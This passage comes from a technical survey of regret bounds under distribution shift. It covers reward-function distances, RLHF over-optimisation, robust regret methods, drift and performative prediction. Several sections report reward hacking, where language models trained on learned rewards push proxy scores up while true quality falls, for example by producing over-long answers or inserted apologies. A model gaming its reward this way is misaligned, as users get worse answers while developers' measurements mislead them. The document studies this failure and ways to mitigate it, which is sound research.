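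where ‖r‖ is the root-mean-square size of r in the data. The theorem states L for the original rewards, but the proof needs it for the rewards after EPIC has removed the shaping and scaled them to size 1. Otherwise, dividing both rewards by 1,000 would divide the regret by 1,000 and the shift term by a million. With an EPIC distance of 0.02, ‖r‖ = 1 and the other numbers as before, the bound is 11.2. *Pareto Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Diverse Expert Policy Generation* (2024) later used this Lipschitz version to justify controlling the EPIC distance between the rewards it learns.

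Comparing reward functions directly can reveal errors that testing the policy would miss. If a user prefers A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks them A, C, B, the agent chooses correctly while A is available but picks C, the worst option, when it is not.

Gleave and colleagues tested EPIC in PointMaze, a simulated task where an agent must get around a wall to reach a goal. They measured each reward's distance from the true one on data from random actions, an expert policy and a mixture of the two. They also trained new policies on each reward and recorded the average true return over nine runs, where values closer to zero are better.

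| Reward | Distance, random data | Distance, expert data | Distance, mixed data | Return | Return with the wall moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Learned from reward labels | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Learned from comparisons | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| Adversarial, states only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
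| Adversarial, states and actions | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.000 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

Among the four learned rewards, those with a low distance also give good returns, even after the wall moves. Gleave and colleagues designed another reward, Mirage, to defeat the method. It equals the true reward except near one distant state, where it is higher than at the goal. Random actions rarely reach that state, and the expert is even less likely to. On random data, Mirage therefore has a smaller distance from the true reward than any learned reward does, but a policy trained on it does about as badly as the worst policy trained on a learned reward. The regret bound still holds, because the Mirage policy is far from the data and B(t) is large. But B(t) depends on where the policy will go, which is hard to know before training it. The mixed data reveal Mirage's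 error because the expert's moves lead around the wall and random moves then stray from the goal.

The adversarial methods learn a reward from demonstrations and train a policy alongside it. Those policies achieved returns of −5.4 and −5.1, close to the best in the table, but new policies trained from scratch on the finished rewards did very badly. The learned rewards were apparently adequate only for the outcomes the original policies produced.

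*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) criticizes EPIC's regret bound for comparing only optimal policies, since training usually stops short of the optimum. It also argues that EPIC's bound measures regret in a way that misses what matters in practice, and that EPIC gives neither an upper nor a lower bound on worst-case regret as *STARC* defines it. The STARC distances use the environment's dynamics and provide both bounds for every pair of policies. The theory covers finitely many states and actions and needs no Lipschitz condition. As *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) explains, the lower bound is useful because it rules out a large distance between two rewards whose difference would cause little regret.

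Gleave and colleagues had already noted that no distance between reward functions can give a lower bound on regret for every environment. If the next state is random whatever the agent does, all policies are equally good and regret is zero under any reward. STARC avoids this by fixing the dynamics, so it is less informative about an environment with different dynamics.

### Over-optimisation

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers from a language model, and a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer. Training then pushes the language model towards answers with high predicted reward. At first this usually improves the answers, but if training continues, the predicted reward keeps rising while the true quality peaks and then falls. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton documented this pattern in 2023, using a stronger "gold" reward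 model in place of human judgement. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), the resulting answers may be repetitive, too long or exaggerated in style.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) found the same pattern with rubrics, lists of criteria for grading an answer. In a run on medical questions, the training score and the gold score on a different benchmark rose together for about 240 steps. The gold score then peaked at 31.2% and declined, while the training score kept rising to 72%. In a similar run on science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps.

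In the earlier example with 1% bad answers, regret depends on the strength of optimisation. Best-of-n sampling draws n answers and returns the one with the highest score. With n = 100, the draw includes a bad answer 63% of the time, and the regret is about 0.32. *Privacy Without Regret* (2026) notes that for a fixed error in the reward model, regret can grow like √n. The win rate, or how often the chosen answer scores at least as well as a random one, is n/(n + 1). Going from 16 samples to 1,024 raises the win rate from 94% to 99.9% but can multiply regret by eight.

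Developers often limit optimisation by subtracting a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, equal to the KL divergence from it divided by β. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) bounds the regret of the resulting policy, with the penalty included in its value, by

(β/2) · C · Var_P(r̂ − r).

The coverage ratio C is the largest factor by which an answer can be more likely under the trained policy than in the data. This maximum is also taken over policies trained on any weighted average of r and r̂. None of these rewards has to be smooth.

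In the example, with the reference policy's own answers as data and β = 10, training raises the share of bad answers from 1% to 2.7%. The regret is 0.013 and the bound is 0.048. With β = 100, over 99% of answers are bad, the regret is 0.54, and the bound is about 18, which is too large to be useful. Coverage and smoothness are therefore alternatives, since a policy that stays close to the data needs no Lipschitz condition. However, such a policy may have to give up good answers that are rare in the data.

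How much an error matters also depends on which answer it concerns. Scoring a bad answer above the best one is a familiar danger, but *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) shows that giving it a middling score can also do harm. If that score is above the policy's current average, gradient training may move towards the bad answer and stall there for a while, even though the best answer still has the highest score.

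### Treating the rewards as the outcome

Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, avoid comparing texts altogether. They fix a prompt and list its n possible answers. The uncertain outcome is the whole vector of rewards (r₁, …, r_n), and the distance between two vectors is the sum of the absolute differences. A policy that gives answer i with probability π_i has value

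V = π₁r₁ + … + π_n r_n,

which is linear in the reward vector. A rival that always gives answer i leads it by

(1 − π_i) · r_i − Σ π_j r_j,

where the sum is over the other answers. None of the coefficients is larger than 1 in size, so regret has Lipschitz constant 1 in the reward vector, as in treatment choice when only outcomes can shift. Two almost identical texts can have completely different rewards, since each text is a separate coordinate of the vector.

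Here the answers correspond to treatments, and their rewards to potential outcomes. As *The Policy Cliff* (2025) emphasises, a small change in the rewards can abruptly change the best policy. This happens only when answers are nearly tied, so keeping the old choice loses little reward.

Because users have different preferences, Wang and colleagues consider all distributions of reward vectors in a Wasserstein ball of radius δ around the learned reward vector r̂. Value is linear in the reward, so only a distribution's average vector matters. The possible averages are exactly the vectors r̂ + Δ with |Δ₁| + … + |Δ_n| ≤ δ. The average cannot be further from r̂ than the distribution is, and shifting all the mass from r̂ by Δ gives an average of r̂ + Δ.

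The worst case is now easy to find. Against a rival that always gives answer i, raising r_i by one unit increases the regret by 1 − π_i. Lowering the reward of another answer j by one unit increases it by π_j, which is never more than 1 − π_i because the probabilities add up to 1. The adversary therefore spends the whole budget on answer i, and

worst-case regret = max over i of [r̂_i + δ(1 − π_i)] − Σ π_j r̂_j,

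where the last sum is over all answers.

Suppose the learned rewards are 1, 0.8 and 0, and δ is 0.5. If the policy always gives the first answer, the worst change raises the second reward to 1.3, for a regret of 0.3. Now let the policy give the second answer with probability q and the first otherwise. Its regret is 0.7q if the adversary raises the first reward, and 0.3 − 0.3q if the adversary raises the second. The larger of these two regrets is smallest when they are equal, at q = 0.3. The best probabilities are therefore 0.7, 0.3 and 0, with a worst-case regret of 0.21. The third answer has probability 0 because its reward would still be well below the other two even if it rose to 0.5.

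| Policy | Value under the learned reward | Worst-case value | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the first answer | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Probabilities 0.7, 0.3, 0 | 0.94 | 0.59 | 0.21 |
| Probabilities 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| All three equally often | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.73 |

Among policies that always give the same answer, the one with the highest learned reward has the lowest worst-case regret, as in treatment choice. For δ up to 0.2, the first answer's lead in learned reward, its worst-case regret is zero, so randomizing can't improve on it. Beyond that, randomizing lowers worst-case regret. As δ grows, the best policy spreads probability over more answers, and it approaches equal probabilities when δ is very large.

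The policy in the third row has the highest worst-case value, but its worst-case regret is higher than that of always giving the first answer. In this problem, a policy's worst-case value is its learned value minus δ times its largest single probability. The penalty is the same whichever answer has that probability, so it leads to an even split among the top few answers. Wang and colleagues prove that if r̂ ranks all answers correctly, the policy with the lowest worst-case regret earns at least as much true reward as the one with the highest worst-case value. For example, with true rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, the lowest-regret policy earns 0.85 and the highest-value policy earns 0.75. Always giving the first answer would earn 1, so when the ranking is correct, both policies give up reward for protection they do not need.

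### The language-model experiment

A language model has too many possible answers to list, so the training algorithm samples 16 answers to each prompt and adds a bonus to the learned reward. The bonus approximates the choice of an adversary that favors answers with a high score and a low probability under the current policy. In the best version, the algorithm spreads the bonus smoothly over the sampled answers and increases the budget as the model moves away from its starting point. This version also rescales the probabilities within each sample, because the probability of any one long text is tiny. Because of these approximations, the exact formula for worst-case regret motivates the algorithm but does not certify the model it produces.

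Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on prompts from a public dataset about helpful and harmless answers. They used a small reward model for training and a larger gold model, kept out of the training updates, to score the results. The two reward models agreed on 85.7% of answer pairs. Each run had 300 updates, no method used a KL penalty, and the results are averages over five random seeds. The scores below are improvements over the initial model, at the point where each method's gold score peaked.

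| Method | Gold score at its peak | Learned reward at that point | KL divergence from the initial model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case regret, smooth bonus and growing budget | 1.43 | 2.53 | 32 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 2.80 | 39 |
| PPO | 1.20 | 2.35 | 27 |
| Worst-case regret, bonus for one answer | 1.17 | 2.42 | 29 |
| Worst-case value | 0.79 | 2.55 | 33 |

GRPO and PPO are standard training algorithms that use the learned reward as it is. Four other methods for countering over-optimisation, including two that combine several reward models, peaked between 0.87 and 1.00. The worst-case value method had moved about as far from the initial model as the best-scoring method, so staying closer to the initial model does not explain its low score. The low score is consistent with the theory that the worst-case value criterion discards useful information about the ranking of answers.

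The advantage over GRPO is less secure. The simpler version of the regret method did worse than both standard algorithms, so the result depends on the smooth bonus and the growing budget. Wang and colleagues chose the winning version's settings from 20 combinations using validation data scored by the stronger model, which may favour that version. The gold score is also a model's output, and without it a developer would not know when to stop training. When they used a better reward model, which agreed with the gold model on 95.2% of pairs, the methods performed much more similarly.

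### Can a reward for text be Lipschitz?

The regret method needs a limit on the reward model's errors, though it does not need similar texts to have similar rewards. Wang and colleagues show that a total budget of 0.5 leads to the same policy as allowing every answer's score to be wrong by up to 0.25. That limit has to cover answers unlike any that people have rated. A Lipschitz condition could supply it by using the errors measured on rated answers to bound the errors on similar ones, given a suitable distance between texts.

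One candidate is the Levenshtein distance, the fewest characters one must insert, delete or replace to turn one text into another. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) recommends it as a basis for Lipschitz continuity in language models. Different texts are at least one edit apart, so every reward between 0 and 1 has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. This bound is of little use because, for a single decision with L = 1, the shift term 4L · B exceeds the whole range of rewards once the policy's answers are, on average, more than a quarter of an edit away from the data. A much smaller L would be unrealistic, because adding one character can change a dose from 10 mg to 100 mg and make a good answer dangerous.

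A model can be made smooth under Levenshtein distance. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (2025) develops Lipschitz constants for text classifiers, including tighter local ones that hold around a given sentence. Local constants at the rated texts would be enough to extend an error bound to new texts, since every pair of texts compared in the argument includes a rated one. But the error r̂ − r also depends on the true reward r, which training cannot make smooth.

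*Projected Distillation* (2026) assumes a weaker kind of smoothness. It requires that a gap in value, averaged over the policy's next choice, change at most in proportion to the number of edits to the preceding text. Without this assumption, its analysis would penalize changing one token (the unit of text a model processes) as much as changing a hundred.

A distance based on meaning would suit the true reward better, since it would place paraphrases close together and the two doses far apart. Learned rewards fit such a distance poorly. *reWordBench* (2025) changed the inputs of leading reward models in ways that preserved either the meaning or the correct ranking. Small changes caused large drops in accuracy, sometimes to well below chance, and altering a few words could reverse a model's preference. Such a model has a very large Lipschitz constant under any distance that treats paraphrases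 as close. Training reward models to give paraphrases similar scores made them more robust to paraphrasing and to other kinds of change.

Most theoretical work measures distance between the vectors of numbers that a neural network uses to represent text. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (2026) gives the usual justification for assuming that rewards are Lipschitz in these vectors: networks built from standard components are Lipschitz on any closed and bounded set of inputs. The Lipschitz constant is then finite but may be enormous, and the argument again leaves out the true reward. *Entropy-informed Decoding* (2026) tested smoothness directly by slightly perturbing the vectors for 100 prompts in mathematics, coding and science, and found that the model's predictions changed little. The paper considers this good evidence that rewards based on the model's own log-probabilities are smooth,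 but warns that other rewards may not be.

These vectors may at least help to detect a shift. In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026), a reward model had learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. For several prompts, the paper compared eight over-optimised answers with eight normal ones. The network's internal vectors were much less similar between the two groups than within each group. A distance based on them would therefore reflect the move away from normal answers, but it would not show how the true reward changes.

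*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) presents a method meant to keep training in regions where the learned reward is not steep. Its theory assumes that the learned reward is smooth and that actions have Gaussian noise. These assumptions fit robot control more closely than text.

*Aligning Few-Step Diffusion Models with Dense Reward Difference Learning* (2024) directly measured how sharply several reward functions for images change, dividing changes in reward by distances in the internal space of an image generator. The largest ratios were between 0.0018 and 0.0025, and typical ones were far smaller. These values depend on the units of distance, and the largest ratio in a sample is only a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant. The images came from the generator before fine-tuning, so the measurements do not cover the images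 that optimising the reward would produce.

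## Shifts that build up over time or respond to the policy

A policy that stays in use for T periods may face a different distribution in each of them: Q₁, Q₂, …, Q_T. If the policy was optimal under P, adding up the one-period regret bound gives

total regret ≤ 2L · [W1(P, Q₁) + … + W1(P, Q_T)].

The table shows this bound for L = 1 and four patterns of drift.

| Distance from P in period t | Bound after 100 periods | Bound after 10,000 periods | Growth |
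|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, then half as much each period | 0.4 | 0.4 | bounded |
| 0.1/√t | 3.7 | 40 | like √T |
| 0.1 in every period | 20 | 2,000 | linear |
| 0.001t | 10 | 100,000 | quadratic |

Total regret is therefore bounded if the total shift is finite, and it grows more slowly than T if the average shift goes to zero. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, total regret cannot exceed T, so the last bound eventually becomes useless. A policy that has regret under P adds R(π; P) to the total in every period.

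A policy's initial advantage can delay the loss from a gradual shift. If the profits of untrained Kenyan firms rose by 13 KSh a year while those of trained firms stayed the same, training every firm would remain better than training none for about 12 years.

Retraining helps with slow drift. If a developer uses, in each period, the policy that was best for the previous period's distribution, the distances in the bound are those between consecutive periods, W1(Q_(t−1), Q_t). In the last row of the table, each of these distances is 0.001, so the bound falls to 0.2 after 100 periods and 20 after 10,000. A single permanent jump adds to the bound only in the period when it happens.

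### Drift with a limited stock

This advantage disappears when decisions share a limited resource. Suppose a seller has 50 units and receives 100 orders, one at a time, for one unit each. The first 50 orders pay 1 each. The last 50 pay either 1.2 or 0.8, and the seller doesn't know which. If the seller accepts *a* early orders, the regret is 0.2*a* when later orders pay more and 0.2(50 − *a*) when they pay less. The worst-case regret is smallest at *a* = 25, where it is 5. With 1,000 orders and 500 units, this minimum would be 50. The distribution changes only once, by 0.2, but by then the seller cannot undo the early decisions.

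*Online Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Based Non-stationarity* (Jiang, Li and Zhang, 2020) studies a general version of this problem. In each period, the decision-maker sees an order, decides how much of it to accept, earns a reward and draws on several resources. Regret is how much less total reward the decision-maker earns than someone who knew all the orders in advance.

Jiang and colleagues define the distance between two orders as the largest difference, over all possible decisions, in their reward or their use of any resource. This definition makes rewards and resource use Lipschitz in the order, with constant 1. The paper's Wasserstein budget W_T limits the sum over all periods of the W1 distance between the true distribution of orders and a forecast. If there is no forecast, the average distribution over the T periods replaces it. In the example, each half is 0.1 away from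 the average, so the sum is 10, and it grows in proportion to T.

Their algorithm keeps a price for each resource and accepts whatever earns the most after paying for the resources at these prices. It also has a plan for how much to use in each period, based on the forecast, or spread evenly if there is none. After each decision,

new price = old price + (amount used − amount planned)/√T,

with zero as the lowest possible price. In the example, the plan is half a unit per order, so the price rises by 0.05 after each acceptance and falls by 0.05 after each refusal. It starts at zero and reaches 1 after 20 orders. From then on the seller accepts about every second order, which makes about 35 acceptances in the first half. The final regret is about 7 if later orders pay 1.2 and about 3 if they pay 0.8.

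Jiang and colleagues prove that regret is at most on the order of max(√T, W_T). No algorithm can improve on this by more than constant or logarithmic factors. The √T term comes from the randomness of orders and remains even if the forecast is perfect. If there are finitely many types of order, and each has some minimum probability in every period, a different algorithm removes the √T term but not the W_T term.

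Neither bound requires the seller to know W_T, but the seller must react to the remaining stock. Jiang and colleagues show that if a policy ignores how much stock it has used and has regret of order √T when the forecast is right, then some forecast error with W_T of order T^(3/4) makes its regret proportional to T.

The regret bound also holds with total variation in place of W1, but it can be much looser. If later orders pay 1.002 or 0.998 instead of 1.2 or 0.8, the Wasserstein sum falls from 10 to 0.1, but the sum of total variation distances stays at 50 because the early and late orders still share no values.

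### Uncertainty about the environment

The distributions can also stay fixed while the agent's knowledge of them changes. Gouverneur, Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues (2022), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, consider an agent that has a prior distribution over possible environments. They define the minimum Bayesian regret as the best expected total reward for someone who knows the environment, minus the best for someone who has to learn it from experience. For a reward with Lipschitz constant L, it is at most

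L · Σ E[W1(outcomes under the optimal policy, outcomes expected from the history)],

where the sum is over all steps.

The best learner does at least as well as Thompson sampling, so the proof analyzes Thompson sampling instead. At each step, Thompson sampling draws an environment from the current beliefs and takes the action that would be best in it. The proof compares the mean of one reward function under two distributions at each step, so Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality applies directly and the factor is L instead of 2L. Gouverneur and colleagues state the Lipschitz condition for outcomes and actions, but the distributions in the bound cover outcomes and states. If the state can vary, the argument also requires that the optimal action change gradually with it, which is unnecessary in bandit problems.

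Suppose arm A always pays 0.5, while arm B always pays either 0.4 or 0.6, with equal prior probability. Until the agent tries B, the payoffs it expects are 0.1 away from the true ones in W1. Thompson sampling tries B with probability 1/2 at each step, so the expected distances add up to

0.1 · (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …) = 0.2.

The minimum Bayesian regret is therefore at most 0.2, however long the agent continues. For a long run, it is actually 0.05, which the agent achieves by trying B immediately.

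For rewards between 0 and 1, total variation can again replace W1. With two arms equally likely to be the best, a further argument bounds regret by about 83 after 10,000 steps. This bound grows like √T and also covers noisy rewards.

### Rewards that are smooth in the context

*Tracking Most Significant Shifts in Nonparametric Contextual Bandits* (Suk and Kpotufe, 2023) uses the Lipschitz condition for a different purpose, which is to let the learner predict one patient's result from a similar patient's. The condition says that each arm's average reward differs between two patients by at most the distance between their contexts. It does not limit how fast rewards change over time. Suk and Kpotufe measure that change by adding up the total variation distances between consecutive distributions of contexts and rewards. As in earlier examples, this measure requires no smoothness in the outcome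 but can count a tiny fall in every reward as a large shift.

Let V be the sum of these distances and d the number of context variables. Regret compares the chosen arm with the best arm for each person at each time. Suk and Kpotufe prove that no method can guarantee a regret of lower order than

T^((1+d)/(2+d)) + V^(1/(3+d)) · T^((2+d)/(3+d)),

unless the number of changes, N, is small enough for (N + 1)^(1/(2+d)) · T^((1+d)/(2+d)) to be smaller. With one context variable and no drift, this is T^(2/3). The drift term grows like T^(3/4).

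Both V and N include changes that may never affect the learner's regret. If a drug stops working for elderly patients but only young patients arrive, the learner loses nothing. Suk and Kpotufe therefore count a shift only once every arm has built up substantial regret among people similar to the one who has just arrived. Their method matches the lower bound up to logarithms, with this smaller count in place of N, and does not require the times of the shifts as input.

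### When outcomes respond to the policy

A policy can also cause a shift itself. If a bank predicts that an applicant is likely to default and charges a high interest rate, the high rate makes default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call such predictions performative. They write D(θ) for the distribution of outcomes when the bank uses a model with parameters θ, and call the response ε-sensitive if

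W1(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε · ‖θ − θ′‖ for all θ and θ′.

For example, if applicants manipulate their characteristics and the shift is −εθ, then changing θ moves every applicant a distance of exactly ε times the size of the change.

Here a Lipschitz condition applies to the distribution as a function of the policy. Let V(θ; D(θ′)) be the value of model θ when outcomes follow the distribution that θ′ produces. The value of actually using θ is v(θ) = V(θ; D(θ)), and the difference between two models is

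v(θ) − v(θ′) = [V(θ; D(θ)) − V(θ; D(θ′))] + [V(θ; D(θ′)) − V(θ′; D(θ′))].

Only the distribution changes in the first bracket, so if the reward has Lipschitz constant L_z in the outcome, this bracket is at most L_z · ε · ‖θ − θ′‖. Only the model changes in the second, so if the reward for any fixed outcome has Lipschitz constant L_θ in the parameters, that bracket is at most L_θ · ‖θ − θ′‖. Adding the two bounds shows that v is Lipschitz in θ with constant L_θ + L_zε.

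### Stable and optimal models

A model is stable if it is the best one for the distribution it produces, so retraining on that distribution would return the same model. A stable model has zero regret in the usual sense, which compares policies under one distribution. But it may not be optimal, because another model might do better under the distribution that other model would produce. The optimal model is the one with the highest v.

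An example from Perdomo and colleagues, put in terms of loans, shows the difference. Half of the applicants have X = 1 and half have X = −1. The bank forecasts a repayment probability of 1/2 + θX, and its loss is the squared error. The true probability is 1/2 + 0.2X + 0.2θX, so raising a forecast by ten percentage points raises actual repayment by two percentage points. This gives ε = 0.2.

| Model | θ | Forecast for X = 1 | Actual repayment for X = 1 | Average loss |
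|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the response | 0.2 | 70% | 74% | 0.1940 |
| Stable | 0.25 | 75% | 75% | 0.1875 |
| Optimal | 0.333 | 83.3% | 76.7% | 0.1833 |

The optimal forecast is wrong by almost seven points. Its loss is lower because more extreme forecasts make repayment more predictable. A bank that cares about accurate probabilities might still prefer the stable model.

The two models cannot be far apart if the loss is strongly convex in θ with constant c, which means that moving a distance t away from the best model for a fixed distribution raises the loss by at least (c/2)t². Let t be the distance between the stable and the optimal model. Under the stable model's distribution, the optimal model is worse by at least (c/2)t². It has to make this up by changing the distribution, and that can improve its value by at most L_zεt. Hence

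t ≤ 2L_zε/c.

The net advantage of the optimal model is at most L_zεt − (c/2)t², which never exceeds (L_zε)²/(2c). In the example, c is 2, and the optimal model's loss changes by 2/3 when an outcome changes from 0 to 1, so L_z = 2/3 is enough. The bounds are 0.133 for the distance and 0.0044 for the loss, while the actual differences are 0.083 and 0.0042.

Here, retraining from θ = 0.2 gives 0.24, 0.248 and 0.2496, so each round removes four fifths of the remaining distance to the stable model. In general, if the slope of the loss in θ changes by at most β per unit change in the outcome or in θ, each round multiplies the distance by at most ρ = εβ/c. Retraining converges when ρ is below 1 and can diverge when ρ is above 1. *Unified Inference Framework for Single and Multi-Player Performative Prediction* (2026) gives an example with squared error in which the average outcome is εθ. Each round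 of retraining multiplies θ by ε, so with ε = 1.2 the model moves further from the stable point at zero each time.

### Searching for the optimal model

The stable model loses 0.0042 per decision compared with the optimal one, so using it forever makes regret grow linearly with time. To do better, a learner has to try other models and see how people respond.

If v is Lipschitz, this is a Lipschitz bandit problem, in which every θ is an arm and nearby arms have similar rewards. A standard method for such problems, the zooming algorithm, tries arms throughout the space and then searches more finely where results are good. Up to logarithms, its regret is of order

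T^((d+1)/(d+2)) · (L_θ + L_zε)^(d/(d+2)),

where d is at most the number of parameters and is smaller if few models are close to optimal. For d = 1 this grows like T^(2/3), and for d = 10 like T^(11/12), which is almost linear.

Jagadeesan, Zrnic and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Regret Minimization with Performative Feedback*, point out that an ordinary bandit algorithm wastes information. After using θ, the bank sees individual outcomes from D(θ), not just the average loss of θ, so it can calculate how any other model θ′ would have done on those outcomes. The only unknown is the effect of the change from D(θ) to D(θ′), which is at most L_zε · ‖θ − θ′‖.

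Suppose the bank has used θ = 0.2 for long enough to know D(0.2), and wants to predict the loss of θ = 0.333. That model has a loss of 0.201 on the outcomes the bank has seen. The response can change this by at most (2/3) · 0.2 · 0.133 ≈ 0.018, so the loss must be between 0.183 and 0.219. The true value, 0.1833, is at the lower end. An ordinary Lipschitz bandit would start from the observed loss of 0.194 and allow an error of 0.24 either way, because it also has to use L_θ, which is about 1.67 here.

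The algorithm of Jagadeesan and colleagues uses these narrower intervals to discard models without trying them. Its regret is, up to logarithms and a term for the complexity of the model class, of order

√T + T^((d+1)/(d+2)) · (L_zε)^(d/(d+2)).

The regret bound no longer depends on L_θ, so it holds even if the reward jumps as the parameters change. If people don't respond to the policy at all, ε is zero and only the √T term from sampling error remains. The value of d is also no larger than for the zooming algorithm.

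Regret is of order √T even when people respond to the policy, if their response adds a linear function of θ to everyone's outcome. The learner then only has to estimate the coefficients of that function. The reward must still be Lipschitz in the outcome, but v can be very irregular.

### Weaker conditions on the response

The sensitivity condition can fail when people act on a threshold. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, give the example of schools that help students whose predicted chance of graduating is below a cutoff, so a slightly lower prediction can abruptly change a student's prospects. The overall distribution may still change gradually if predictions are spread out, because a small change in the model moves only a few students across the cutoff, but it jumps if many students have the same prediction and cross it together.

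In an extreme case, the model is a single forecast θ between 0 and 1, and the outcome is 1 if θ is below 1/2 and 0 otherwise. No stable model exists, and retraining on the latest outcome alternates between 0 and 1. Farina and Perdomo avoid the problem by letting the learner choose at random among several models. Suppose the learner has used T models, and its total loss on the observed outcomes exceeds that of the best fixed model by at most G. Then choosing one of the T models at random is stable up to an expected error of G/T. This needs no condition on D(θ), because standard online algorithms keep G small whatever the outcomes are, even if they depend on the current model. In the extreme case, retraining on all past outcomes settles near 1/2, which happens to be optimal too. In the loan example, the same method leads to the stable value 0.25 rather than the optimal one, because G is calculated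 from the observed outcomes and doesn't account for how people would have responded to another model.

Randomizing also avoids a computational obstacle. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that once ρ is slightly above 1, finding a single stable model is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, a problem that probably has no efficient algorithm.

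Trying many models can be impractical, since a large platform may be able to introduce only a few dozen a year. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) reduces the number of models needed for a stability error of δ to about d · log(1/δ), up to smaller factors, where d is now the number of parameters. The loss must be convex in θ, but the response can again be discontinuous. If the response is Lipschitz and ρ is at most 1, averaging the parameters of these models gives a single stable model, so randomization is unnecessary.

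Other work keeps a sensitivity condition but changes the distance. *Nonlinear Performative Prediction* (2025) compares the prediction errors under the two distributions, so a shift that leaves the errors unchanged does not count. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) studies prediction sets that must contain the true outcome with a given probability. Because a small change in an outcome can move it from inside the set to outside, the paper uses total variation instead of W1. It proves that the guarantee is impossible in general if the sensitivity constant is 1 or more.

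In practice, outside drift and responses to the policy can occur together. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) assumes that a share α of the distribution changes for outside reasons and only the rest responds to the model. If β limits how fast the slope of the loss changes with the outcome, the average loss from using θ is convex with constant at least

c − 2(1 − α)εβ.

When this constant is positive, the loss has a single minimum, which makes it easier to keep regret low by trying nearby models. In the loan example, where everyone responds and c and β are both 2, the constant is 1.2. With a sensitivity of 0.6, the constant would be −0.4, and the loss could have several local minima. If only half the distribution responded at that sensitivity, the constant would be 0.8.
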